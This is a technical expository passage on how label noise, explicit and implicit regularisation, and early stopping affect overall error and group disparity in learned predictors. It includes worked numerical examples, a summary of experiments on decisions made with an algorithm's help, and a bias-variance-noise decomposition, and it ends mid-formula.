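# Accuracy and group disparity in learned predictors: how noisy training data and implicit regularisation change the trade-off

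## What accuracy, disparity, noise and regularisation mean here

A learned predictor is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. Banks fit such rules to old loans to judge applicants, and hospitals fit them to earlier patients' records to help with diagnosis. The rules often make more mistakes about one group of people than about another. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cite face-recognition systems whose accuracy varies by demographic group, and a tool for predicting reoffending whose false-positive rate was twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones.

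A developer cannot always fit a separate rule for each group. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from basing decisions on race or sex, and according to *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025), it is commonly read as ruling out separate models too. With one rule for everybody, a change that helps one group may hurt the other. Much research on fair machine learning therefore assumes a trade-off, and tries to make the predictor as accurate as possible while keeping some difference between groups below a limit. But the trade-off does not always appear. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites projects in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by allowing for bias in the data they already had.

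### Errors and gaps

The *overall error* of a predictor is its average loss over the whole population, so each group counts in proportion to its size. The loss measures how wrong a single prediction is. It might be 1 for a wrong yes-or-no decision and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between a predicted number and the true one. The *error gap* is the difference between two groups' average losses, and the *worst-group error* is the highest average loss of any group.

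Suppose group A makes up 90% of a population and group B 10%, and a predictor makes errors on 5% of A and 20% of B. Its overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, and its error gap is 15 percentage points. The table compares it with three possible replacements.

| Predictor | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | Error gap | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 15 points | 20% |
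| Better for both groups | 4% | 10% | 4.6% | 6 points | 10% |
| Better for A, worse for B | 4% | 25% | 6.1% | 21 points | 25% |
| Equal errors | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0 points | 12% |

The replacement with errors of 4% and 25% lowers the overall error only because A is so large. Among 1,000 people, it makes 9 fewer mistakes about A and 5 more about B. Weighting groups by size is a choice, and Fallah and colleagues note that planners sometimes weight both groups equally so that the larger one does not dominate. With equal weights, the replacement is worse than the original predictor, with an error of 14.5% rather than 12.5%.

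Equalising the error rates at 12% removes the gap, but it adds 63 mistakes about A per 1,000 people and removes only 8 about B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making a better-off group worse off solely to reduce a disparity. Group B is better off at 12% than with the original predictor, but if the predictor with errors of 4% and 10% is also available, choosing 12% for both groups leaves both worse off than they could have been.

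The *accuracy–disparity frontier* is the set of predictors whose overall error or chosen gap cannot be reduced without increasing the other. If the table listed every available predictor, the frontier would consist of the one with errors of 4% and 10% and the one with equal errors. Liang and colleagues define a somewhat larger frontier, because they count one predictor as better than another only if it has lower error in both groups and a smaller gap.

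Liang and colleagues also worked out when a concern for equality could justify raising both groups' errors, as in the move from 4% and 10% to 12% and 12%. The answer depends on the inputs. The inputs are "group-balanced" if the rule that is best for A gives A the lower error and the rule that is best for B gives B the lower error. No such move is then justified, because some available rule would do better on every count. The inputs are "group-skewed" if even the rule that is best for B leaves B with more errors than A. Raising both groups' errors may then be the only way to bring them closer together. The researchers suggest that skew could arise, for example, when the inputs mean the same thing for both groups but are measured more accurately for one.

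### Equal decisions and equal errors

The *prediction gap* is the difference between two groups' average predictions, or between their rates of favourable decisions, regardless of accuracy. Closing this gap can conflict with closing the error gap.

Suppose that 80% of applicants in A and 50% in B would repay a loan. A lender who approves exactly the applicants who would repay makes no errors, so the error gap is zero, but the prediction gap is 30 points. If the lender instead approves 80% of each group, the prediction gap is zero. The decisions about A can still all be right, but at least 30% of those about B are wrong. If the lender approves 65% of each group, at least 15% of the decisions about each are wrong. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the favourable outcome, which here is repaying. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair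 Representations* that if the favourable decision is equally common in both groups, their error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates. This is because each group's error rate is at least the difference between its approval rate and its base rate, and the differences between a single approval rate and base rates of 80% and 50% add up to at least 30 points.

Equal error rates leave a prediction gap. Suppose the lender approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in each group. The error rate is 10% in both groups, but the lender approves 74% of A and 50% of B. When these two approval rates are the same across groups, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives the prediction gap as the difference in base rates times the difference between the two approval rates, here 30 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 24 points. To close the gap while keeping the errors equal, the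 lender would have to approve good and bad borrowers equally often, which makes its decisions uninformative. In a population that is 90% A and 10% B, such a lender would be wrong about at least 23% of applicants, which is the error rate from approving everyone.

Regulators still have a practical reason to look at the prediction gap. Bargh (2026) observes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that it can be computed without knowing anyone's true outcome, and that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Bargh recommends comparing base rates before relying on it.

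### Signal and noise

A person's outcome is y = f(x) + ε, where x is the person's inputs, f(x) is the average outcome among people with those inputs, and ε is the variation that the inputs do not explain. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the variance of f(x) divided by the variance of ε. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) shows how this ratio limits accuracy. When f(x) and ε are independent, no predictor can explain more than SNR/(1 + SNR) of the variance in the outcome. The limit is 50% at a ratio of 1 and 20% at a ratio of 0.25.

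Real predictors explain less of the variance than is possible, and the relative shortfall is larger when the noise is strong. Hastie and colleagues fitted a well-tuned penalised regression to 200 simulated training examples with 100 inputs. It explained about 45% of the variance where 50% was possible, but only 10% where 20% was possible. In their experience, 20% is more typical of noisy observational data than 50%, so low signal-to-noise ratios deserve most of the attention.

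*Label noise* is error in the outcomes a predictor learns from. It can be random, as when someone mistypes a diagnosis, or systematic, as when a clinic regularly misses a disease in one kind of patient. *Feature noise* is error in the inputs. Fallah and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, give the example of credit scores, which are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups.

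Noise can also contribute to the gap, depending on how the loss is defined. Suppose the random part of the outcome has variance 1 in group A and 4 in group B, and a predictor has learned f perfectly. If the loss is the squared distance to the observed outcome, as in Fallah and colleagues, the predictor still has an error gap of 3. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) measures the distance to f itself, which gives the same predictor no gap. Both conventions are valid, but results under one do not automatically carry over to the other.

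### Explicit regularisation

A predictor that fits noisy examples as closely as it can will reproduce some of the noise. *Explicit regularisation* adds a penalty or constraint to the training objective to favour smaller or simpler solutions. The standard example is *ridge regression*. In linear regression the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights, or coefficients, form a vector β. With n training examples whose inputs fill the matrix X and whose outcomes fill the vector y, ridge regression minimises

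(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

that is, the average squared training error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution is

β̂ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. When λ = 0 and the inverse exists, this is ordinary least squares. For a single input whose average square is s, a positive λ multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s/(s + λ). With λ = 1, an input with s = 9 keeps 90% of its coefficient and an input with s = 0.25 keeps 20%. When inputs are correlated, the same shrinkage applies along each independent direction in which the data vary. Ridge thus shrinks hardest where the data vary least, which is also where noise disturbs the least-squares coefficients most.

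Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, consider p coefficients drawn at random with total expected squared size r², and noise of variance σ². The best penalty is then λ = σ²p/(r²n), which is proportional to the noise variance and inversely proportional to the number of examples, n. Two groups with different amounts of noise would therefore need different penalties if fitted separately, but a shared model has only one.

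### Implicit regularisation

*Implicit regularisation* is a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that comes from the training procedure or the form of the model, without an explicit penalty. It matters especially for an *overparameterised model*, one with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, because infinitely many parameter settings usually give such a fit. The usual training procedure is gradient descent, which starts from initial parameters and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest.

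If a linear model has two coefficients and a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and outcome 5, any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 fit it exactly. Every step of gradient descent is a multiple of (1, 2), so training that starts from zero ends at β = (1, 2). This is the smallest exact fit, with a squared size of 5, against 25 for (5, 0) and 6.25 for (0, 2.5). Gradient descent from zero also reaches the smallest exact fit in any other least-squares problem with more coefficients than examples. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) explains that it never leaves the space that the training inputs span, and that space contains only one exact fit, the smallest. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that ridge regression with a tiny λ ends close to the smallest fit, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to λ.

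This preference can determine which group the predictor gets wrong. A *core feature* is an input that predicts the outcome in every group. A *spurious feature* is correlated with the outcome in most of the training data but not in every group. Suppose the first input in the example is a core feature, with the outcome always five times its value, and the second is spurious: when the first input is 1, the second is 2 in the majority and −2 in the minority. The coefficients (5, 0) are right for everyone. If the training example comes from the majority, the coefficients (1, 2) also have zero training error, and gradient descent finds these instead. They predict 5 for the majority but 1 − 4 = −3 for the minority, whose true outcome is also 5.

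Training data with yes-or-no outcomes are linearly separable if some linear rule classifies every example correctly. The logistic loss, the usual training loss for such problems, then has no minimum, because scaling up the coefficients of a correct rule always brings the loss closer to zero. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, from any starting point, the coefficients grow roughly like the logarithm of the number of gradient descent steps, while their direction approaches that of the largest-margin classifier, the rule whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Examples far from the boundary contribute exponentially less to each step, so the nearest ones eventually determine the direction. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the error in the direction is typically of order 1/log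 t, which shrinks much more slowly. Other training methods can favour different rules, and the paper gives the popular method Adam as one that changes this result.

### Early stopping as a kind of ridge

*Early stopping* ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum. In least squares, gradient descent starts from zero and takes very small steps for a training time t (the number of steps times the step size). Along a direction in which the data have mean square s, the coefficient then reaches a share 1 − e^(−ts) of its least-squares value. Under ridge, the share is s/(s + λ). If λ = 1/t, the early-stopping and ridge shares are 9.5% and 9.1% when ts = 0.1, 63% and 50% when ts = 1, and almost 100% and 91% when ts = 10. Stopping earlier therefore acts much like a stronger ridge penalty.

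Ali and colleagues proved that, for any set of inputs and any stopping time t, the risk of early stopping (the expected squared error in the coefficients) is at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge at λ = 1/t. Their proof compares the errors of the two methods in each direction separately. The error from shrinking the coefficients is never larger under early stopping than under ridge, and the error from noise is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. When each method uses its best setting and the risk is averaged over signals with no favoured direction, the ratio of early stopping's risk to ridge's lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, it was 1.004.

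Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, showed that, under technical conditions on the inputs, the risk of early stopping is within a constant factor of ridge's on every linear regression problem whose true pattern is linear. Ridge, even with the best λ, can be worse than early stopping by a power of the sample size. The percentages above suggest why, since ridge still removes 9% of a coefficient that early stopping keeps where the data vary strongly. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reached nearly the opposite ranking, finding that the best penalty is close to efficient and the best stopping time is not. The ranking depends on where the signal lies, and that analysis takes a setting in which ridge with the right λ is already optimal.

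The correspondence between early stopping and an explicit penalty also holds, more loosely, outside least squares. For any smooth convex loss, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ratio of the two solutions' sizes lies between 0.585 and 3.415 and that the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) again sets the penalty strength λ to 1/t, where t is training time, and shows that the stopped solution's loss plus a penalty of strength λ/4 is never more than the lowest total attainable with a penalty of strength λ. The logistic-regression paper also shows that when labels are noisy and the model is overparameterised, well-timed stopping brings the logistic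 loss down towards the best possible value as data accumulate, whereas continuing to train towards the largest margin drives the loss on new cases to infinity.

None of these bounds distinguishes between groups. In the population split 90% to 10% between two groups, error rates of 5% and 20% give an overall error of 6.5% and a gap of 15 points. Error rates of 6% and 11% give the same overall error but a gap of only 5 points. Two training procedures can therefore have the same accuracy but very different disparities. Subramonian and colleagues found, in a solvable ridge model with two groups, that there may be a penalty or training time at which the gap under a shared model is no wider than it would be with a separate model for each group.

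Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give some reason to expect accuracy and fairness to improve together. They study scores that are right on average, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome. They add up two kinds of net disparity: differences in outcome between groups at the same score, and differences in score between groups with the same outcome. The weighted total equals the mean squared error times a fixed number that reflects how unevenly the outcome is distributed across the groups, so the total must fall as accuracy improves. But disparities in opposite directions cancel within that total, and it does not include the error gap. A predictor's errors on two groups can still go from 5% and 20% to 4% and 25%. The identity therefore leaves open when a change in training moves the overall error and the gap in the same direction.

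## Estimating two group averages: when ignoring group membership is more accurate

One of the simplest predictors takes the average past outcome in a person's group as its prediction for that person. An even simpler one ignores the groups and predicts the same average for everyone. Using separate averages creates a gap between the groups' predictions, and it can be less accurate even when the groups really differ. Each separate average is computed from fewer examples, so it contains more noise, and with little data this noise can outweigh the benefit of capturing the difference between the groups.

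*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this problem formally. An algorithm learns from a limited sample of past outcomes and then predicts the outcomes of new people, either using or ignoring their group membership. The prediction either settles the decision (automation) or goes to a person who combines it with their own beliefs (assistance). Under automation, there is a trade-off between accuracy and disparity only if the true difference between the groups exceeds a threshold ξ (xi), which depends on the noise (Remark 3). Above ξ, using group membership lowers the error but raises the disparity, while below ξ, ignoring it lowers both.

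### A version with two averages

The following calculation is not from the paper. It is a simplified version, worked out here to show where such a threshold comes from.

Group B makes up a share p of the population and group A the remaining 1 − p, and the n training examples contain the groups in the same proportions. (In the previous section, p was the number of coefficients.) Each outcome is the true average of the person's group plus random noise with variance σ², and the two true averages differ by Δ. The excess error is the squared difference between a prediction and the true average of the person's group, averaged over the population and over possible training samples. It excludes the noise in new outcomes, which adds σ² to any predictor's average squared error.

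The pooled average of all n outcomes has a noise variance of σ²/n. It is also systematically wrong about both groups, because A's true average is pΔ away from the overall average and B's is (1 − p)Δ away. Weighting the squares of these distances by the group sizes gives p(1 − p)Δ², so

excess error of the pooled average = σ²/n + p(1 − p)Δ².

Separate averages have no systematic error. The average for B rests on np examples and has a noise variance of σ²/(np), which contributes σ²/n once it is weighted by B's share. Group A contributes the same amount, so

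excess error of the separate averages = 2σ²/n.

Estimating a second average therefore costs σ²/n, however the population divides, and ignoring the difference costs p(1 − p)Δ². Separate averages are more accurate only if |Δ| > ξ, where

ξ² = σ²/(n·p(1 − p)).

This ξ is also the standard deviation of the estimated difference between the groups, so separate averages are worthwhile only if the true difference is larger than the typical error in estimating it. The signal-to-noise ratio is p(1 − p)Δ²/σ², where the signal, p(1 − p)Δ², is the variation in outcomes that group membership explains. The condition |Δ| > ξ holds exactly when this ratio exceeds 1/n.

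With 100 examples, σ = 1 and groups of equal size, ξ = 0.2. If the true difference is 0.1, the pooled average has an excess error of 0.0125, compared with 0.020 for the separate averages, so ignoring the groups is more accurate and also leaves no prediction gap. If the true difference is 0.5, the pooled average's excess error rises to 0.0725 while that of the separate averages stays at 0.020, so removing the gap by pooling more than triples the excess error.

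Noise also makes the estimated gap unreliable. With normally distributed noise and a true difference of 0.1, separate averages put the groups in the wrong order in about 31% of samples. The estimated difference averages 0.18 in absolute value, nearly twice the true difference.

### Shrinking the difference

A predictor can also use part of the estimated difference. Let d be the difference between the two sample averages, and let the predictor keep a share c of it while leaving the overall average unchanged. Then c = 0 gives the pooled average, c = 1 gives the separate averages, and the expected prediction gap is c|Δ|. The excess error is

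σ²/n + p(1 − p)[(1 − c)²Δ² + c²ξ²].

In the square brackets, (1 − c)²Δ² is the cost of removing part of the true difference and c²ξ² is the cost of keeping part of the noise. Their sum is smallest at

c* = Δ²/(Δ² + ξ²),

where the excess error is (1 + c*)σ²/n. The table shows the results for the same 100 examples.

| Share of the difference kept (c) | Excess error if Δ = 0.1 | Expected gap if Δ = 0.1 | Excess error if Δ = 0.5 | Expected gap if Δ = 0.5 |
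|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.0725 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0120 | 0.02 | 0.0504 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.0131 | 0.05 | 0.0281 | 0.25 |
| 0.86 | 0.0174 | 0.086 | 0.0186 | 0.43 |
| 1 (separate) | 0.0200 | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.50 |

The best share, c*, is 0.2 for a true difference of 0.1 and about 0.86 for a true difference of 0.5. Keeping more of the difference, up to c*, makes the predictor more accurate but widens the prediction gap. Keeping more than c* increases both the error and the gap, so the accuracy–disparity frontier runs from c = 0 to c = c*. Separate averages (c = 1) are never on the frontier if there is any noise, because noise makes c* less than 1.

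At a true difference of 0.1, the pooled average has a lower error and a smaller expected gap than the separate averages. The best predictor lowers the error further, from 0.0125 to 0.0120, but has an expected gap of 0.02. A developer who cares about the gap would therefore lose little accuracy by choosing the pooled average. At a true difference of 0.5, narrowing the expected gap from 0.50 to 0.43 improves accuracy, but narrowing it any further reduces accuracy.

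In practice Δ is unknown, so c* is too, and choosing c from the same data adds error. A classical theorem shows that, with normal noise and only one difference to estimate, no method is at least as accurate as the separate averages for every Δ and more accurate for some. Shrinking therefore relies on prior knowledge of how large the difference could be, though this can be rough. A fixed share c is more accurate than separate averages whenever |Δ| is below ξ√((1 + c)/(1 − c)). For example, shrinking the difference by 10% (c = 0.9) helps as long as the true difference is less than about 4.4ξ, or 0.87 in the example above.

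### Small groups

The threshold ξ rises when one group is small, because that group's average is then based on fewer examples. With σ = 1 and a true difference of 0.1, separate averages need more than 400 training examples to be more accurate than the pooled average if the groups are the same size. They need about 1,100 if the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, and about 10,100 if it makes up 1%. Two groups that are below the threshold in a small dataset can therefore be above it in a larger one.

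Suppose B makes up 10%, there are 100 examples and the true difference is 0.3. This is just below the threshold of 0.33, so pooling is slightly more accurate overall than separate averages. B's excess error is 0.083 with the pooled average, 0.100 with separate averages and 0.050 at the best c, which is about 0.45. Almost all the benefit of choosing c well goes to B, because A's excess error is about 0.011 in all three cases.

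The same c is best for both groups, since each group's excess error is σ²/n plus a fixed multiple of the bracketed term in the formula above. The error gap is also a multiple of that term, so in this model it always rises and falls with the overall error, and only the prediction gap can conflict with accuracy. In this example, the error gap is 0.072 with the pooled average, 0.089 with the separate averages and 0.040 at the best c.

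### How early stopping shrinks the difference

Training by gradient descent can produce the same shrinkage without anyone choosing c. We can write the prediction as an intercept plus a coefficient b times a group variable, which equals p for members of A and −(1 − p) for members of B. This variable has an average of zero and an average square of p(1 − p). The least-squares value of b is the estimated difference d.

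Wu and colleagues write a step of gradient descent as the old coefficients minus η times the average, over the training examples, of the prediction error multiplied by the input. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the intercept starts at the pooled average and b starts at zero, the intercept stays where it is and each step changes b to

b − ηp(1 − p)(b − d).

Every step closes a fraction ηp(1 − p) of the remaining distance between b and d. After t steps, b has reached cd, with

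c = 1 − (1 − ηp(1 − p))^t.

The formula shows why early stopping shrinks the difference more when one group is small. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 50 steps, the predictor keeps 72% of the estimated difference if the groups are equal in size, 36% if B makes up 10% of the examples and 5% if B makes up 1%. Stopping after 50 steps therefore narrows the prediction gap, even though the training objective has no term for it. Larger networks can also learn the patterns of a minority more slowly.

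Some of this extra shrinkage is appropriate, because the estimated difference is noisier when one group is small. In ridge regression, a penalty of strength λ on b alone leaves a share p(1 − p)/(p(1 − p) + λ) of the difference. Setting λ = σ²/(nΔ²) makes this equal to the best share, c*, for any group sizes. This λ is the one-coefficient case of the best penalty that Ali and colleagues derived.

The best time to stop training depends on the relative sizes of the groups. With 100 examples, a true difference of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the best stopping point for equal groups is about 78 steps. If B makes up only 10% of the examples, the best predictor keeps 69% of the difference, which takes about 130 steps. Stopping after 78 steps would keep only 51%. A developer who tuned the number of steps on balanced data would therefore stop too soon on the unbalanced data, and most of the extra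 error would be in the predictions for B.

*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) generalises this result to any least-squares problem. The coefficients that gradient descent reaches from zero after a given number of steps also solve a generalised ridge problem, whose penalty can differ in strength between directions in the data. In the two-group case, 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to a ridge penalty of 0.098 if the groups are equal in size and 0.157 if B makes up 10% of the data.

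### Where the two-average model no longer applies

The results depend on the squared-error loss. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, a small change in a prediction matters only if it moves an applicant across the cut-off. Shrinking the difference could therefore change no decisions, or many at once.

In this model, group membership is also known, both in training and in use. Keeping any share of the difference means giving people different predictions because of their group, which the law may forbid. A lender who must ignore group membership has to use c = 0 even if the true difference is far above the threshold. If the predictor has other inputs, leaving out the group label does not guarantee equal predictions, because some of those inputs may be correlated with it.

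Other inputs also mean that no single predictor is best for both groups. Fallah and colleagues studied two groups that share one linear predictor but whose outcomes depend on the inputs in different ways. They found that estimating the predictor from limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the overall loss rises only slightly. Noise can therefore shift the error gap in either direction, unlike in the two-average model.

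A similar conflict can arise without any noise when there are more than two groups. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) describes a model trained to screen 1,152 patients for obstructive sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep. Adding sex and age group to the inputs lowered the training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error for women under 30 fell from 38.1% to 26.8%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The same pattern appeared in test data.

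The error for these two groups rose even on the training examples, so overfitting to noise cannot explain the increase. The researchers point to models that are too simple to represent how group attributes combine. In one stylised example, all young men and older women have a condition, and no young women or older men do. A linear classifier cannot represent this pattern because it adds one fixed amount for being young and another for being female. The best such classifier makes 24 errors on 101 people, compared with 50 for a classifier without the group attributes. However, all 24 errors are on young women, for whom the classifier without group attributes made none.

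### When a person makes the final decision

Under assistance, a person makes the decision and may already hold beliefs about the groups, so the gap that people experience is not the gap in the algorithm's predictions. Gillis and colleagues show that this can reverse the results for automation. In a disparity reversal, removing group membership from the algorithm increases the disparity in the final decisions, even though it would reduce the disparity of the algorithm alone. In a trade-off reversal, the relation between accuracy and disparity also changes, so a design that involves a trade-off under automation may not involve one under assistance.

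Wömmel (2025) explains in *On Human Factors in Machine Fairness* that an algorithm that ignores group membership does too little to correct a decision-maker's mistaken beliefs about the groups. A prediction that is the same for men and women provides no evidence about whether they differ, so the decision-maker keeps relying on their initial belief.

The two-average model can illustrate both reversals, again with numbers that are not from the paper. The groups are equal in size, there are 100 examples, σ = 1 and the true difference is 0.1. A manager takes the overall average from the algorithm but believes the groups differ by 0.5, and the standard deviation of that belief is 0.4. If the algorithm outputs only the pooled average, the manager's decisions have a gap of 0.5. If it outputs both group averages, the manager combines the estimated difference with the prior belief. The estimated difference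 has a standard deviation of 0.2, so Bayes' rule gives it a weight of 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.8 and the prior belief a weight of 0.2. The expected gap falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

| Who decides | Information used by the algorithm | Excess error | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | Pooled average | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Algorithm alone | Separate averages | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| Manager with algorithm | Pooled average | 0.050 | 0.50 |
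| Manager with algorithm | Separate averages | 0.018 | 0.18 |

Ignoring group membership reduces both the excess error and the gap if the algorithm decides, but increases both if the manager does. A trade-off that exists when the algorithm decides can also disappear when the manager does. For example, if the true difference is 0.5 and the manager believes it is 0.8, using separate averages reduces the manager's excess error from 0.033 to 0.017 and the gap from 0.80 to 0.56.

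These reversals occur only when the manager exaggerates the difference between the groups. If the true difference is 0.5 and the manager initially believes the groups are equal, separate averages lower the excess error from 0.073 to 0.019 but create a gap of 0.40, so the trade-off remains. Whether removing group membership narrows the final gap therefore depends on what decision-makers believe, which a test of the algorithm alone cannot measure.

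### Experiments with assisted decisions

Gillis and colleagues registered a laboratory experiment in November 2022 to test the effect of group information. They planned to recruit 1,250 US adults online, who would estimate how well other people had done on a six-question mathematics test. Each participant would see up to 12 profiles, each giving a test-taker's gender, age range and whether they had a four-year college degree. The reward would depend on the squared error of each estimate, so participants would do best by giving their honest best guess.

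An assistant gave participants the average score of earlier test-takers. The study planned three pairs of conditions. In each pair, one condition used the average for test-takers of the profile's gender, and the other used the average regardless of gender. The simplest pair, with 125 participants per condition, did not match test-takers on anything else. The main pair, with 375 per condition, also matched them on age range, and the third pair, with 125 per condition, matched them on both age range and degree. Half of the participants in each condition would see the same profiles as the other half with the genders swapped, so age and education could not account for any difference between the estimates for women and men.

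The main hypothesis was that gender-specific averages would raise the estimates for women relative to those for men. The researchers calculated from pilot data that the main pair alone would have a 90% chance of detecting a 6-percentage-point effect. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Gillis (2025) reported that the experiment confirmed that excluding protected characteristics from a decision aid can have unintended consequences for fairness. The experiment supports the claim that the final disparity can depend on what the aid includes, but it is weaker evidence of why it does. Wömmel points out that the researchers did not ask participants what gender difference they expected before showing them the averages, although these prior beliefs are central to the model.

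Wömmel's own experiment did measure them. In September 2024, 1,251 US participants judged eight candidates, four men and four women, who had taken a mathematics and science test. Participants first estimated the probability that each candidate had scored in the top half of 400 test-takers. They then saw whether an algorithm classified each candidate as a top or low performer, revised their estimates and decided whom to hire. Hiring a top performer raised a participant's payment from $2.50 to $5, and hiring a low performer reduced it to zero.

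One group of participants saw an algorithm that used the candidate's gender, and another saw one that did not. A third saw one that left out month of birth, to check whether people react to the removal of any input. All three versions gave identical classifications, because the candidates' scores on a similar test were by far the strongest predictor. Removing gender therefore took away no useful information, and any effect had to come from how participants responded to the algorithm.

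Participants revised their beliefs somewhat less when the algorithm ignored gender, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.071, where p is now the probability of a result at least this large if there were no true effect). Removing the month of birth had no detectable effect. In hiring, ignoring gender raised by 63% the odds that a participant would hire a man but reject a woman with the same characteristics (p = 0.021).

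That figure needs caution because it comes from 728 participants, after Wömmel excluded those who had initially rated the women higher on average, and it leaves out every pair in which a participant hired only the woman. With these exclusions, the figure can reflect a rise in discrimination against women but not an offsetting rise in discrimination against men. Hiring rates among the 728 participants changed much less. They hired 50.0% of men and 50.4% of women when the algorithm used gender, and 51.1% of men and 48.6% of women when it did not. The gap changed by 2.9 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.526).

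Participants' prior beliefs may explain why the overall change was so small. On average, they gave men a 57.6% probability of being top performers and women 56.7%. With so little average bias to correct, the model of Gillis and colleagues would not predict a large overall effect. It would predict a stronger reaction among participants with more biased beliefs, but Wömmel found no such pattern in how much participants revised their estimates (p = 0.75) and only weak evidence of one in hiring (p = 0.089). Wömmel concludes that participants may have trusted the algorithm less once they knew it ignored gender.

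Some decisions did not follow from participants' beliefs about the candidates. About a quarter of the 728 participants hired at least one candidate whom they thought more likely than not to be a low performer, and these choices favoured women. Better predictions cannot remove a disparity caused by such preferences.

Wömmel cites a 2019 study from outside the laboratory, in which Albright found that US judges overrode a risk-assessment tool's recommendations to set stricter bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants.

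## Income, mortality and house values: when better data shrink both error and the gap

With more training examples, the separate averages in the previous section become more accurate for both groups, and the two groups' errors move closer together. In models with many inputs, extra examples may leave the gap as wide as before, in which case the developer needs better inputs or a different kind of model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed how to split an error gap into parts that need different remedies. They recommend doing this before constraining a model to be fair, because a constraint can reduce accuracy, whereas better data can improve both accuracy and fairness. They assume the recorded outcomes are correct, so their analysis does not cover labels that are systematically wrong for one group.

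### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. For a person with inputs x, the best possible prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss given x. The main prediction for that person is the average of the models' predictions under squared loss, or their majority vote for a yes-or-no decision.

The *noise* at x is the expected loss of the best possible prediction. The *bias* is the loss of the main prediction when we compare it with the best possible one. The *variance* is the average loss of the individual models' predictions when we compare them with the main one. Averaged over the members of a group g, these give

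error_g = noise_g + bias_g + variance_g

and the expected error gap is the absolute value of

(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B).

In the earlier two-average example with 100 training examples, 10% of them from group B, the error gap was 0.072 for the pooled average and 0.089 for the separate averages. With 1,000 examples, the gap for the separate averages falls to 0.009 because it comes entirely from variance. The gap for the pooled average comes entirely from bias, so it stays at 0.072.

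A difference in noise means that the inputs predict the outcome better in one group than in the other, and the remedy is to measure additional inputs. A difference in bias means that the form of the model fits one group better, and the remedy is a richer model. For example, a straight line may follow a curve closely only where most of group A lies. A difference in variance typically arises when a flexible model is trained on few examples of one group, or when that group's inputs vary widely. More examples reduce it, especially if they come from the group with the higher variance.

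A stronger regularisation penalty or earlier stopping lowers variance and raises bias by different amounts in each group, so a setting that prevents overfitting may still widen the gap. Constraints that equalise errors also work by adding bias or variance, usually to the group with less noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups and the inputs stay the same, adding bias or variance is the only way to close the gap. They consider the added error reasonable only if the model is already close to the best possible one and the developer cannot measure anything more.

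For yes-or-no decisions, bias, variance and noise interact. Where the majority vote of the trained models is wrong, variance lowers the error, because a model that disagrees with the vote is right. Noise is multiplied by 2q − 1, where q is the share of trained models that agree with the best possible prediction. Suppose that the best possible prediction is wrong 10% of the time in both groups, and that the trained models agree with it 95% of the time in A and 80% in B. The error is then 0.9 × 10% + 5% = 14% in A and 0.6 × 10% + 20% = 26% in B. Variance alone would create a gap of 15 points, and noise reduces it to 12, even though the noise is the same in both groups. Under squared loss, equal noise would not change the gap.

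A developer can estimate the variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Separating noise from bias is harder, because both can remain no matter how many examples are added. Under squared loss, though, the noise is the same for any two models that use the same inputs, so comparing them can reveal a difference in bias.

### Learning curves for income, mortality and book reviews

To judge whether more data would help, Chen and colleagues trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted a curve to each group's error:

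error_g(n) = a_g·n^(−k_g) + δ_g

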